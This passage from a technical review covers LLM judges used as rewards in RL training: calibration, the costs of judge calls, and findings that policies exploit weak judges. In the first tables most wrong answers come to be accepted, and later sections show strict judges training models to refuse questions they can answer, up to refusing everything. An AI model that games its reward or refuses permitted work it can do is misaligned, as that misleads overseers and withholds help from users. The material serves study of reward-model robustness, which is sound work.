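Wang calibrated the judge before training in each of the 12 pairings of a small policy and a judge. The judges read a grade-school maths problem and a solution, without a reference, and answered "yes" or "no" when asked if the final answer was correct. Wang took the difference between the log-odds of "yes" and "no", fitted *a* and *b* on 4,000 answers from the two starting policies, and used the calibrated score as the reward. Wang then kept *a* and *b* fixed for 150 to 250 training steps.

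To count false positives, Wang set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge accepted 80% of right answers at the start. A stricter threshold would have rejected more right answers and more wrong ones. The last column of the table gives the step at which the fooled fraction, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, reached 0.3.

| Judge | Policy | AUC at the start | Wrong answers accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Fooled fraction reaches 0.3 |
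|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | step 49 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | step 45 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | step 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | step 23 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | step 17 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | step 23 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | step 19 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | step 13 |
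| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | step 14 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 55% → 99% | step 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | step 34 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | step 17 |

False-positive rates rose in every pairing, to between 47% and 99%. Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest judge in the table, gave a calibrated score of 0.82 to the wrong total of 31 pictures from the earlier example.

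Policies tended to fool stronger judges less. The rank correlation between a judge's starting AUC and its later fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow, because the 12 pairings share judges and policies. AUC doesn't explain all of the difference, since the policy fooled the OLMo-2-7B judge more than the Llama-3.1-8B judge even though both started with nearly the same AUC.

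The fit didn't reliably predict which judges would resist exploitation. In eight of the pairings, the slope of the fit (*a*) tied with one other measure as the best match for the later fooled fraction among those Wang tried. Wang then fixed a prediction in advance and tested it on three new judges. Predictions from the slope were off by 0.19 on average, twice the error of predictions from AUC. Three judges are too few to be conclusive, but the slope mostly reflects how extreme a judge's raw scores are, which is weak evidence of what a policy can exploit.

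### A calibrated reward that held

Agnihotri and Kapoor report the opposite result with a stronger judge. Their judge is a version of Qwen3.8-27B trained to answer multiple-choice questions with a probability for each option. Given a problem and a solution, it outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. It does this in one pass without generating text, which takes little compute. They asked each question with the options in both orders, averaged the two results and applied the Platt map. They fitted the map to 1,024 labelled answers from four models other than the policy.

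They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO for 100 steps on competition maths problems, changing only the reward between runs. One run used the exact answers, another used random rewards, and a third used the ordinary 27B judge from the start of this section, which they call a softmax judge. It has the same underlying model, prompt, averaging and calibration, but not the extra training. MATH500 is a set of 500 held-out problems.

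| Reward | MATH500 accuracy | ECE on the policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% | – |
| Random | 72.8% | – |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 0.141 |
| Trained judge | 76.8% | 0.074 |
| Exact answers | 76.9% | – |

The trained judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the reward never overstated quality on average. This correction therefore held by the definition of durability used for the others. The policy's answers grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens on average, but they grew just as much when exact answers were the reward, so the extra length is unlikely to be an exploit.

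The judge also ranked answers well within groups, which matters more for GRPO than ECE does. When exactly one of eight rollouts was right, the judge gave it the highest score 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the softmax judge and 12.5% by chance.

On hard problems, the trained judge was overconfident. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran another 50 steps of training from the same starting policy on the 1,758 problems it mostly failed, adding partial credit for solutions that went wrong late. The judge's average score was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The policy reached 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for one trained on the same problems with exact answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

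The change in the policy's accuracy explains part of this. In the labelled sample, 36% of the answers were right. A fall in accuracy from 36% to 17% lowers the log-odds of a right answer by about 1.0, so an answer with a calibrated score of 0.50 should have scored about 0.27. The same reasoning explains why the scores were slightly too low in the main run, where the policy was right far more than 36% of the time.

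Both researchers work at FuturixAI, the company that built the trained judge. They also ran training only once with each reward. The company has released the judge under an open licence, so others can repeat the test.

### Why the two results differ

Calibration alone can't explain why one set of judges failed and the other didn't, because both studies fitted the same kind of map before training and then froze it. Agnihotri and Kapoor also didn't train a policy on uncalibrated scores from the same judge, so their results don't show that calibration helped. For the trained judge, *a* was 1.04, so the map did little more than lower all the scores. The softmax judge had nearly twice the calibration error, yet its scores also stayed below the policy's true accuracy throughout, and its policy improved almost as much. The 1.3-point difference between the two policies is within the noise.

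The studies differ in several other ways.

| | Wang | Agnihotri and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.6B to 8B | 27B |
| Judge's AUC | 0.68 to 0.89 at the start | 0.94 and 0.96 during training |
| Policy's accuracy before training | 33% and 61%, grade-school maths | 72%, competition maths |
| Training | 150 to 250 steps of 64 rollouts | 100 steps of 256 rollouts |
| Penalty for drifting from the starting policy | none | 0.001 × KL divergence |
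| Advantages divided by the group's standard deviation | yes | no |

Judge strength is the best-supported explanation. It fits the trend within Wang's results, and it would explain why both 27B judges held up. A judge that can correctly answer nearly every problem leaves the policy few wrong answers to exploit. If this explanation is right, the result won't carry over to a strong policy trained with a judge of similar ability.

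The policy's accuracy probably matters too, since Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard prompts. But Agnihotri and Kapoor's policy didn't exploit the judge on hard problems either. The share of wrong answers that the judge scored as correct stayed at 9% to 10% throughout that run. Fifty steps may have been too few for exploitation to appear, although most of Wang's policies had begun to exploit their judges by step 25.

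Differences in training length are hard to interpret. Wang's runs had more steps, but Agnihotri and Kapoor's had more total rollouts. In all 12 of Wang's pairings, the fooled fraction reached 0.3 before step 50, so 100 steps would have been enough to see the problem with those judges. But with the strongest judge and the smaller policy, three of four runs either took more than 150 steps to reach 0.5 or never reached it. A 27B judge might remain reliable for 100 steps and still fail by step 500.

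The KL penalty was too weak to explain much. In the two pairings where Wang compared this drift, the policy had moved 5 to 16 nats (the unit of KL divergence) from its starting point when the fooled fraction reached 0.3. A penalty of 0.001 per nat would have lowered an answer's reward by only 0.005 to 0.016 for that much drift, while getting a wrong answer accepted can easily raise it by 0.5.

Dividing by the standard deviation could matter more, because it magnifies small differences between rewards. If all eight rollouts are wrong, and the judge gives four of them 0.10 and the other four 0.14, the advantages are ±0.94 with division but only ±0.02 without it. A calibrated judge's uncertainty appears as small differences like these, so standard GRPO may train the policy to prefer wrong answers that look slightly better. Neither study compared the two versions, so this remains a guess.

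Part of the difference in accuracy may come from how the studies measured it. Wang found no clear gain when the policy always chose the most likely next word. When Wang instead sampled answers at random after 50 training steps, two policies trained on the Qwen2.5-3B judge had improved by 13 and 23 points. Training had made the policies more consistent in giving the answers they already preferred. Agnihotri and Kapoor also sampled answers, though with less randomness, so some of their 4.65-point gain may come from consistency too. The run with exact answers would have the same advantage, so the two rewards may still be equally good. Consistency can't explain the difference in false-positive rates, because Wang measured those on sampled answers.

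### Recalibrating on fresh rollouts

A developer can refit the map during training, but this requires new gold-check labels for the current policy's answers. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest using about a hundred labelled hard answers to fix the overconfidence on hard problems. When they moved the judge from maths to code, a hundred labels reduced its ECE from 0.142 to 0.090. Landesberg and Narayan recommend using 50 to 200 labels to check each new policy.

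A hundred labels are enough to fit two parameters but not to detect a small rise in the gap between acceptance and accuracy. In the example where the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the true gap is 0.35. Measuring it with a hundred labels would leave a margin of error of about 0.11, and reducing that margin to 0.05 would take about 500 labels. Labelling 100 fresh rollouts every 25 steps would cover less than 2% of the rollouts in a run like Agnihotri and Kapoor's. That is trivial for maths problems, but if answers are exact enough to label easily, the developer can use the labels as the reward. For essays or medical advice, people would have to read every answer they label.

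Reweighting old labels avoids the need to collect new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to labelled answers that the current policy is more likely to write, and periodically retrains the reward model during training. Reweighting works poorly when the current policy writes answers that the old one almost never wrote. When Landesberg and Narayan reweighted old answers to represent three different policies, the effective sample was less than 1% of the original, so 1,000 old labels carried less information than ten new ones. They got the answers' probabilities from an unreliable interface. A developer who trains the policy can compute exact probabilities, but they concluded that the lack of overlap between the policies' answers would remain a problem.

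It also matters which rollouts the developer labels. Training is about to reinforce the ones the judge rates highest, so the judge's mistakes on those do the most damage. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained a policy to propose changes to the way other language models are trained. Testing one proposal can take 45 GPU-hours, so the judge, GPT-6-sol, supplied the reward by predicting each proposal's benefit from records of earlier experiments. Three times during training, the researchers tested the proposals that the judge rated highest and added the results to its records, 100 results in all. When they tested randomly chosen proposals instead, the average benefit of the trained policy's proposals was more than a third lower.

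In a longer run, a judge with fixed records ranked pairs of proposals correctly 72% of the time at step 16 but only 37% at step 128, worse than chance. With four rounds of new results, it was still right 61% of the time. Lin and colleagues call this calibration, but the judge reads the new results and can reverse its ranking of two proposals, which refitting the *a* and *b* of a Platt map cannot do.

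For a two-parameter fit, the developer should label answers from the whole range of scores, since labels from the top alone give little information about the rest of the map. If the new value of *a* falls towards zero, the judge's scores no longer separate right answers from wrong ones, and the developer needs to replace the judge or give it new evidence.

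## Judge doubts that become refusals

Most of the judge errors described so far are false acceptances, where a judge accepts a wrong answer. These are more common than rejections of correct answers. In *SLMJury (2026)*, a test of small judges, false acceptances made up 60% to 65% of the three best judges' mistakes.

Rejecting right answers has seemed fairly harmless in training. *TinyV (2025)* measures the harm in wasted prompts, because a policy learns nothing from a prompt when the checker rejects every rollout. When Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, a Qwen policy learned to answer in Chinese and still improved. But that policy had to answer, whereas one that can say "I don't know" can also avoid rejection by giving up.

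### Training a model to abstain

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied this in 814 GRPO runs with two policies, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each run trained a policy on 750 short trivia questions for 120 steps and tested it on about 750 others. An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, and "I don't know" scored 0.5, so answering had the higher expected reward only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. *TruthRL (2025)* uses +1, −1 and 0 for these three outcomes, which gives the same advantages in GRPO.

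Suppose seven of eight rollouts give the right answer to a question, the judge rejects that answer, and the eighth rollout is "I don't know". The refusal gets an advantage of 2.47, the same as a single accepted answer would get among seven rejected ones. *KARL (2026)* makes the same point about groups of wrong answers and refusals, where training favours refusal if abstaining earns any more reward than a mistake.

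The main graders were open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters, which were given no reference answer and returned the probability that an answer was right. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained policies' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies trained with it learned to answer nearly every question. It barely helped to tell the judge to accept only answers it was certain of. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until each judge accepted a chosen share of the answers.

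A judge so strict that it accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones. On PopQA, one of the three question sets, 83% of Llama's answers were right. A judge that accepts only 35% of all the answers must therefore reject at least 1 − 0.35/0.83, or 58%, of the right ones. Ranking the answers better can change which right answers the judge rejects, but it can't lower that minimum.

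### Mistakes about single answers

To test whether accepted wrong answers spread to new questions, Yue and Vance built a grader with no pattern to learn. It accepted a fixed 35% of wrong question-answer pairs, effectively chosen at random. After the policies were trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of their wrong answers on training questions but only 35% to 36% on new ones, about the rate expected by chance. The policies had memorized which wrong answer earned a reward on each question. With real judges, about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions.

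Correct verdicts hardly generalized either, and the graders' knowledge corrected only about one new answer in a hundred. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with its untrained version, which sampled 32 answers per question and abstained on the questions where those answers disagreed most. Both abstained equally often. On a 100-point scale, policies trained on the answer key scored 0.8 points below the untrained version. Those trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge scored 0.3 points above it, and those whose judge saw the reference scored 1.0 above it, but neither gain was distinguishable from zero.

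*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports part of this result. It compares the method from *TruthRL* with an untrained model that withheld its least confident answers. When both answered the same share of questions, the untrained model would have got about 84% of the withheld questions wrong, whichever method withheld them. The paper's trained policy did answer more accurately, with a net gain of about five correct answers per hundred given. Yue and Vance may have seen less improvement because they strongly penalized drift from the starting policy.

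### The capitals of former states

Llama's training questions included 17 about the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, but the Qwen judge at its strictest threshold rejected 11 of those answers. The judge gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being the correct capital of the Roman Republic, below the 98% threshold.

Yue and Vance then asked Llama for the capitals of 270 other former states. Before training, it could name 187 of them. After training, it refused to name 98% of those 187, but only 1% of the 65 present-day capitals it could name before. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to name.

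The table shows how this loss grew as the judge became stricter. The last column is for policies that abstained about as often but learned from an answer key with random rejections added.

| Answers the judge accepts | "I don't know" on new questions | Wrong on new questions | Known former-state capitals refused | Same, random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (usual threshold) | 1% | 18% | 0% | 3% |
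| 64% (as many as the answer key) | 26% | 6% | 42% | 5% |
| 50% | 48% | 2% | 88% | 33% |
| 35% | 61% | 0.4% | 98% | 54% |

The second row is the most worrying because a developer could reasonably choose that threshold, which cut wrong answers by two thirds and barely changed the overall score. But the 42% is an average of five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%, and the figures for two of the other three judges at the same strictness were only 3% and 7%.

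### Changing twelve verdicts

The policy might have stopped answering questions about former states because they are harder, not because of the judge. To test the judge's role, Yue and Vance replaced it with a fixed list of verdicts copied from the Mistral judge at the 35% setting. They then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers the policy had got right.

| Rejected, of the twelve | Capitals refused by Llama | Capitals refused by Qwen |
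|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

Each figure is the average of two runs. The policies kept answering questions about present-day capitals. In a more lenient version, which accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 5% of questions about former-state capitals when the list accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them. The refusal rates didn't overlap between the two sets of three runs, which is strong evidence that the twelve verdicts caused the loss.

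The policies' refusals were also more all-or-nothing than the judges' rejections. At the 35% setting, the OLMo judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about the capitals of former states and 46% of those about present-day capitals. The policy trained on it refused 89% of the former-state questions and 5% of the present-day ones. This may be because a policy that can recognise only the kind of question earns the most reward by answering the kinds whose answers the judge accepts more than half the time and refusing the rest, although an expected-reward rule that Yue and Vance tested did not explain the differences between judges.

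The refusals affected questions of the form "In what country is X?" as well as those about former states. Llama had answered 85 new questions of this form correctly and with high confidence. Under the strictest judges, it refused 83% of them, compared with 42% under random rejections and 3% under the answer key. The judges caused no extra loss in this category at the more lenient setting that matched the answer key.

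### Which errors spread

Yue and Vance put several grader errors on one scale, dividing each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions.

| Grader error | Share of the effect that reaches new questions |
|---|---|
| Accepts wrong answers chosen at random | 0.01 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
| Rejects right answers, as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
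| Accepts wrong answers that all the judges accept | 0.26 |
| Accepts long wrong answers | 0.67 |
| Rejects right answers on certain kinds of question | 0.77–0.87 |

A direct test found no clear difference in how much false rejections and false acceptances spread. An error spreads when it follows a pattern that the policy can detect in the question or in the form of its own answer. So the memorized trivia answers are consistent with the earlier experiments, in which policies learned exploits that fit almost any prompt, such as empty claims of correctness.

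### Why the totals looked normal

The strict judges changed which questions the policies refused but had little effect on how many. At the 35% setting, the policies refused to give an answer they knew on 25.5 of every 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for policies trained with random rejections. In the lenient test with the twelve verdicts, Llama abstained on 8% of new questions when the list accepted the twelve answers and on 6% when it rejected them. When the list rejected them, Llama lost most of its answers in one category even though it abstained slightly less overall.

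The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy wouldn't show this either. Under the strictest Qwen judge, Llama answered only 0.4% of new questions wrongly, so the gap couldn't exceed 0.004, and the correction is durable by that measure. A developer also needs to count refusals by kind of question, among questions the policy could answer before training. Gupta and Joshi likewise recommend reporting results by category and by problem. They cite a study in which policies trained on their own majority votes stopped solving 21.6% of problems while average accuracy held steady or rose.

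A developer can look for such doubts before training, without labels, by having the judge score the answers that the untrained policy gives almost every time and counting the rejections for each kind of question. The strict judges rejected 75% of these answers when they were about former states, compared with 46% and 39% overall for the two policies. The categories must be narrow enough to reveal such doubts. For Llama, capitals as a whole had the lowest rejection rate of ten kinds of question, because most of the training questions on capitals were about familiar countries.

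### Panels, references and thresholds

A majority vote of five judges didn't help at the same strictness. It rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers, and the policies trained on it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the known former-state capitals. The judges doubted the same answers, so outvoting one of them changed little. The panel did separate right answers from wrong ones better than its members, so a developer could loosen the threshold with less risk of accepting wrong answers. At one looser threshold, the panel rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with that setting.

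Showing the Qwen judge a reference answer worked much better. At the usual threshold, the policies trained with it refused none of the known capitals and earned the highest rewards in the study. But when the threshold was so strict that the judge could accept only 35% of answers, Llama refused about 73% of the capitals even with the reference. Calibration can't help at a fixed acceptance rate either, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

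Yue and Vance also kept the usual threshold and raised the reward for "I don't know" to 0.85, using a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This avoided the extra loss of former-state capitals. But the Qwen policy trained with the Qwen judge gave twice as many wrong answers as one trained on the answer key with the same reward for abstaining.

### When refusal takes over

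An answer key can cause refusals too. On NQ-open, another of the question sets, the key graded answers by comparing strings and rejected 37% to 39% of right answers, with these errors spread over all kinds of question. Four of six Qwen runs ended with the policy saying "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, these policies got 4% of new questions right, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

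Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain why a penalty for drifting may not prevent such a collapse. In their model, the gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the policy answers. This factor is 0.25 when the policy answers half the time and about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, so the penalty has almost no effect once the policy has nearly stopped answering. The collapse happens only if answering every question earns less than refusing every question, and if the policy's willingness to answer is partly shared across questions. Within ten updates in their experiments, a 1.5B model stopped answering questions it could still solve.

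### Rewarding agreement with earlier samples

If a grader's knowledge barely carries over to new questions, the policy may not need a knowledgeable grader to learn when to abstain. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

Across six combinations of policy and question set, this reward scored an average of 0.2 points below the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. None of the 18 runs collapsed, and the Qwen policies refused only 9% of the known former-state capitals and the Llama policies 11%. Sonnet and the judge with the reference did better, by 2.0 and 3.1 points, so the method is most useful when neither is available.

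The method depends on how well agreement predicts correctness. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the third question set, answers were right half the time only when 29 of 32 samples agreed. A cutoff of 20 rewarded too many wrong answers and left the policy 3.4 points below the answer key, while a cutoff of 27 closed that gap. Finding a suitable cutoff requires some labelled questions. A very strict cutoff is also harmful. Requiring all 32 samples to agree raised the share of questions about capitals that were refused to 24% and 59%.

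Keeping the votes fixed may also have mattered. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) recomputed the majority answer throughout training. They used maths problems and did not reward abstention. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and even their most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Training on 128 problems or fewer avoided the collapse. Yue and Vance trained on 750 questions but for only 120 steps, so their results don't show that a fixed vote would prevent a collapse in a longer run.

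### Beyond short answers

All these results come from short factual questions and small policies. In three smaller models, the doubts spread more weakly. With the strong drift penalty, 8% to 17% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, compared with 22% to 94% without it.

No one knows whether judge doubts spread this way in open-ended writing. Training on such writing usually offers no fixed reward for declining, so a policy might respond to a doubt with vague or heavily hedged answers instead. As a first step, Yue and Vance had two judges score untrained models' answers to 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests. The judges' rejections of harmless answers didn't concentrate in any category, so there was no category-specific doubt for a policy to learn, and the researchers didn't train one.

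## What repeated judge calls cost in training

Most corrections require more computation from the judge. Order swapping doubles the number of judge calls, a panel of three judges triples it, and a rubric with ten criteria can multiply it by ten. The extra calls hardly matter on a benchmark of a few hundred answers, but a training run produces tens of thousands, and the policy can't learn from any of them until they have scores.

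The number of judge calls in one training step is

calls = prompts × rollouts × orders × judges × criteria × samples

Here *criteria* is the number of criteria that each get a separate call, and *samples* is the number of times the developer runs each call to average out randomness in the judge's output. Lyu and colleagues used 32 prompts per step with eight rollouts each and asked one judge for one verdict per rollout, so each step took 256 calls. The table adds one correction at a time to that setup.

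| Set-up | Calls per step | Calls over 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, one verdict per rollout | 256 | 76,800 |
| plus a second order | 512 | 153,600 |
| plus two more judges | 1,536 | 460,800 |
| plus ten criteria in separate calls | 15,360 | 4,608,000 |
| plus five samples of each verdict | 76,800 | 23,040,000 |

With every correction in place, a single step takes as many calls as the whole of the plain run.

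Comparing every pair of rollouts in a group increases the number of calls even faster. A group of eight has 28 pairs, so it needs 28 calls, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Scoring each rollout on its own takes eight. With both orders, a group of 16 needs 240 calls. Comparing each rollout with one fixed opponent takes only 16 calls for a group of eight, also with both orders, and that number grows in proportion to group size.

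In *MatrixReward*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the extra comparisons. They trained Qwen3-8B on eight A800 GPUs, with Qwen3.6-35B as the judge and three to five criteria per prompt. The judge compared each pair in only one order. The first row of the table shows DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with one overall score per rollout.

| Reward | Calls per group | Judge tokens in the whole run | Average of four benchmarks |
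|---|---|---|---|
| One score per rollout | 8 | 0.07 billion | 56.1 |
| All pairs, all criteria in one call | 28 | 0.52 billion | 62.2 |
| All pairs, one call per criterion | 112 | 2.00 billion | 63.0 |

Comparing pairs used about seven times as many tokens as DAPO and raised the average by 6 points. It beat SAW, which also makes eight calls per group but adjusts the criteria's weights during training, by about 5 points. Judging each criterion in a separate call nearly quadrupled the tokens again and added another 0.8 points. The training judge also graded the benchmarks, so some of the improvement may only be a better fit to that judge's preferences. The method that used the most tokens led DAPO by 17 points on AlpacaEval, where the judge again compares pairs, but by less than one point on WildBench.

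### Tokens and waiting time

The number of calls alone is a poor measure of cost, because providers charge for tokens and a call that compares two answers is longer than one that scores a single answer. In Shen and colleagues' runs, scoring one answer took 1,070 tokens and comparing two on one criterion took 2,321. Comparing them on all the criteria in the same call took only 2,408, because the two answers make up most of the text.

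Scoring a whole rubric in one call saves less money when the judge reasons in writing. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran three LLM judges on one criterion at a time and then on whole rubrics. Judging each criterion separately took about five times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, probably because reasoning accounts for most of the cost and the judge has to reason about every criterion either way.

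How long training waits for the judge depends on when judging starts. If the judge starts after the policy has written all its rollouts, the step takes the sum of the writing, judging and updating times, and the training hardware is idle during judging. With asynchronous scoring, the judge starts on each rollout as soon as the policy finishes it. Writing and judging then overlap, and together they take at least as long as the slower of the two. The judge adds little time if it keeps up with the policy, but a slow judge still delays the update.

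*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) timed both arrangements in May 2026, with 16 H800 GPUs for the policy and another 16 for the judge.

| Reward | Writing and judging | Rest of the step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, no judge | 154 s | 159 s | 313 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B judge, after the writing | 156 s + 247 s | 160 s | 563 s |
| Qwen3.5-35B judge, overlapping | 291 s | 158 s | 449 s |
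| Qwen3-30B judge, overlapping | 179 s | 158 s | 337 s |

With the slower judge, writing and judging would have taken 247 seconds if they had overlapped perfectly. They took 291 seconds, probably because the judge had few rollouts to score at the start and the last rollouts still needed scores at the end. The faster judge added only 24 seconds to the step but was less accurate. On RewardBench v2, a benchmark for reward models, the same reward design scored 78.1 with the faster judge and 85.1 with the slower one.

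The step times also don't account for the judge's extra hardware. If no other run shared the judge's 16 GPUs, the 337-second step used more than twice as much GPU time as the 313-second step without a judge.

Two other systems saved similar amounts of time through overlap. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains models to operate a computer, cut the overhead per round of interaction from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), scoring after the writing lengthened each step by 85% for a 7B model and 33% for a 32B model. Overlapping the two reduced these increases to 26% and 17%. The extra time was a smaller share for the larger model because its steps were already long.

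Overlapping scoring with other work can slow training when the number of GPUs is fixed. *StageBreaker* (2026), which describes a system for training video models, reports that asynchronous scoring made training 20% to 29% slower. The scoring models had their own GPUs, which were busy for only 36% of each step, and this left fewer GPUs for the other work. A developer who can't add hardware may get faster training by having the judge and the policy take turns on the same GPUs.

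### Measured costs

Two more runs show how much of the budget judging can take. In *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), a judge grades every round of a model's web search. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 checks every criterion in a separate call. The table compares them with two runs from earlier sections.

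| Run | Date | Judge | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization* | April 2026 | gpt-oss-120b | four GPUs, plus one for the judge | 11.7 hours, compared with 8.8 without a judge |
| Yazdani and colleagues | September 2026 | GPT-5.5 | judge reached through an API | judging takes about half of each step |
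| Agnihotri and Kapoor | November 2026 | 27B | one RTX PRO 6000 for the policy, one for the judge | judging takes 146 of 340 seconds per step |
| Lyu and colleagues | November 2026 | 0.5B to 35B | one RTX PRO 6000 for everything | 4.8 hours per run, judging included |

In the search experiment, training took a third longer with the judge. The judge also needed a fifth GPU, so GPU-hours rose by two thirds, from 35 to 59. In Yazdani and colleagues' timings, judging half as many criteria cut judging time by 49% to 50% and the whole training step by 24% to 29%, so judging must have taken roughly half of the step when all the criteria were judged.

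Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge is about 16 times the size of their 1.7B policy. It scored 256 answers in two orders after the policy had finished writing, so each GPU was idle while the other worked. Also asking the judge where each solution first goes wrong took a lot of time. On hard problems, a training step took about 4 minutes with the answer key alone and about 13.5 minutes when the judge answered both questions about every solution.

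Reward hacking can shorten a training run. Lyu and colleagues' runs took only 2.7 hours when a non-answer came to dominate the policy's outputs, compared with 5.5 to 7 hours otherwise, because the outputs became so short. A sudden speedup in training is therefore a reason to read some of the answers.

Many calls can also run at the same time, which saves time, though the developer still pays for all of them. *EvoRubrics* (2026), which trains a rubric writer alongside the policy, makes four times as many judge calls as its baseline but takes only 78% longer.

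### Cheaper calls and what they give up

The easiest way to reduce the number of judge calls is to show each pair in one random order, which halves the calls but makes the reward noisier. How much the second order matters depends on the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor asked about one answer at a time, so the order they varied was that of the options "correct" and "incorrect". Without averaging over the two orders, their trained judge lost at most 0.8 points of accuracy on the benchmarks they tested, while an ordinary judge built on the same model lost 5.4 points on one benchmark and 8.8 on another.

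Putting all the criteria into one call saves more, but the judge may overlook some of them. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges were less accurate when they checked all the criteria at once than when they checked each one separately. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* sends its judge up to four criteria per call, so a rubric with ten criteria needs three calls.

Another option is to judge only some of the criteria, since many verdicts don't affect training. In Yazdani and colleagues' data, between 52% and 81% of criteria got the same verdict for every rollout in a group. When the reward is a weighted sum of the verdicts, these criteria cancel out of the advantages. But it is hard to know beforehand which verdicts will differ.

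Yazdani and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the text of each criterion, how hard it is to meet and how well it separates good answers from poor ones. The judge first applies the most informative criterion to all eight rollouts. The method then updates its estimate of each rollout's quality and picks the next criterion. A policy trained this way with half of the criteria met about as many criteria on test prompts as one trained by ordinary GRPO with the full rubric. It scored about 1.2 points lower than a policy trained by their method with the full rubric. Ordinary GRPO scored 2.3 points lower with a random half of the criteria than with the full rubric. Each figure comes from one training run.

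Selecting criteria this way may let the policy stop meeting some of them without losing reward, because the method tends to skip any criterion that every rollout meets, treating it as uninformative. Random subsets, as in Rubric Dropout, at least give every criterion some chance of affecting the reward.

Caching reduces the judge's computation with almost no drawback. All eight rollouts for a prompt share the same instructions, question and rubric, so the judge's server can process that text once and reuse the result. If the shared text has 1,500 tokens and each answer has 500, the judge processes 5,500 tokens per group instead of 16,000. The shared text has to come first and be identical, so the criteria must stay in the same order within a group, which is also better for GRPO.

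*RubriX* (2026) takes caching further with a judge that writes no text. The judge converts the rubric into vectors once, and each later judgment takes about 28 milliseconds, even with a rubric of 150,000 tokens. At that speed, checking 256 answers on ten criteria, one judgment after another, takes about 72 seconds.

Like Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, some other judges read the answer once and return a probability without writing anything. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two such models with LLM judges that reason first. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and took 5 to 350 times as long, but they were significantly more accurate than either model in at most 6 of 27 comparisons. The drawback for training is that a judge that writes nothing can't commit to its own solution before reading the policy's, which was one of the few corrections to survive optimization.

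A knockout tournament among eight rollouts needs seven comparisons instead of the 28 needed to compare every pair. However, it ranks the losers only roughly, because the four that lose in the first round all tie. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, two tournament methods averaged 57.8 and 58.6. An existing method that compares all pairs averaged 61.8, and DAPO, which uses single scores, averaged 56.1. With a weaker policy, the tournament methods came within 1.5 points of the all-pairs method.

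Any comparison also gives the developer less information about what went wrong. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that scores on each criterion determine which of two answers is better, but a preference for one answer doesn't show which criteria it met. Kenton and colleagues' preliminary test suggested that comparisons may also be easier to exploit.

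### Escalation and distillation

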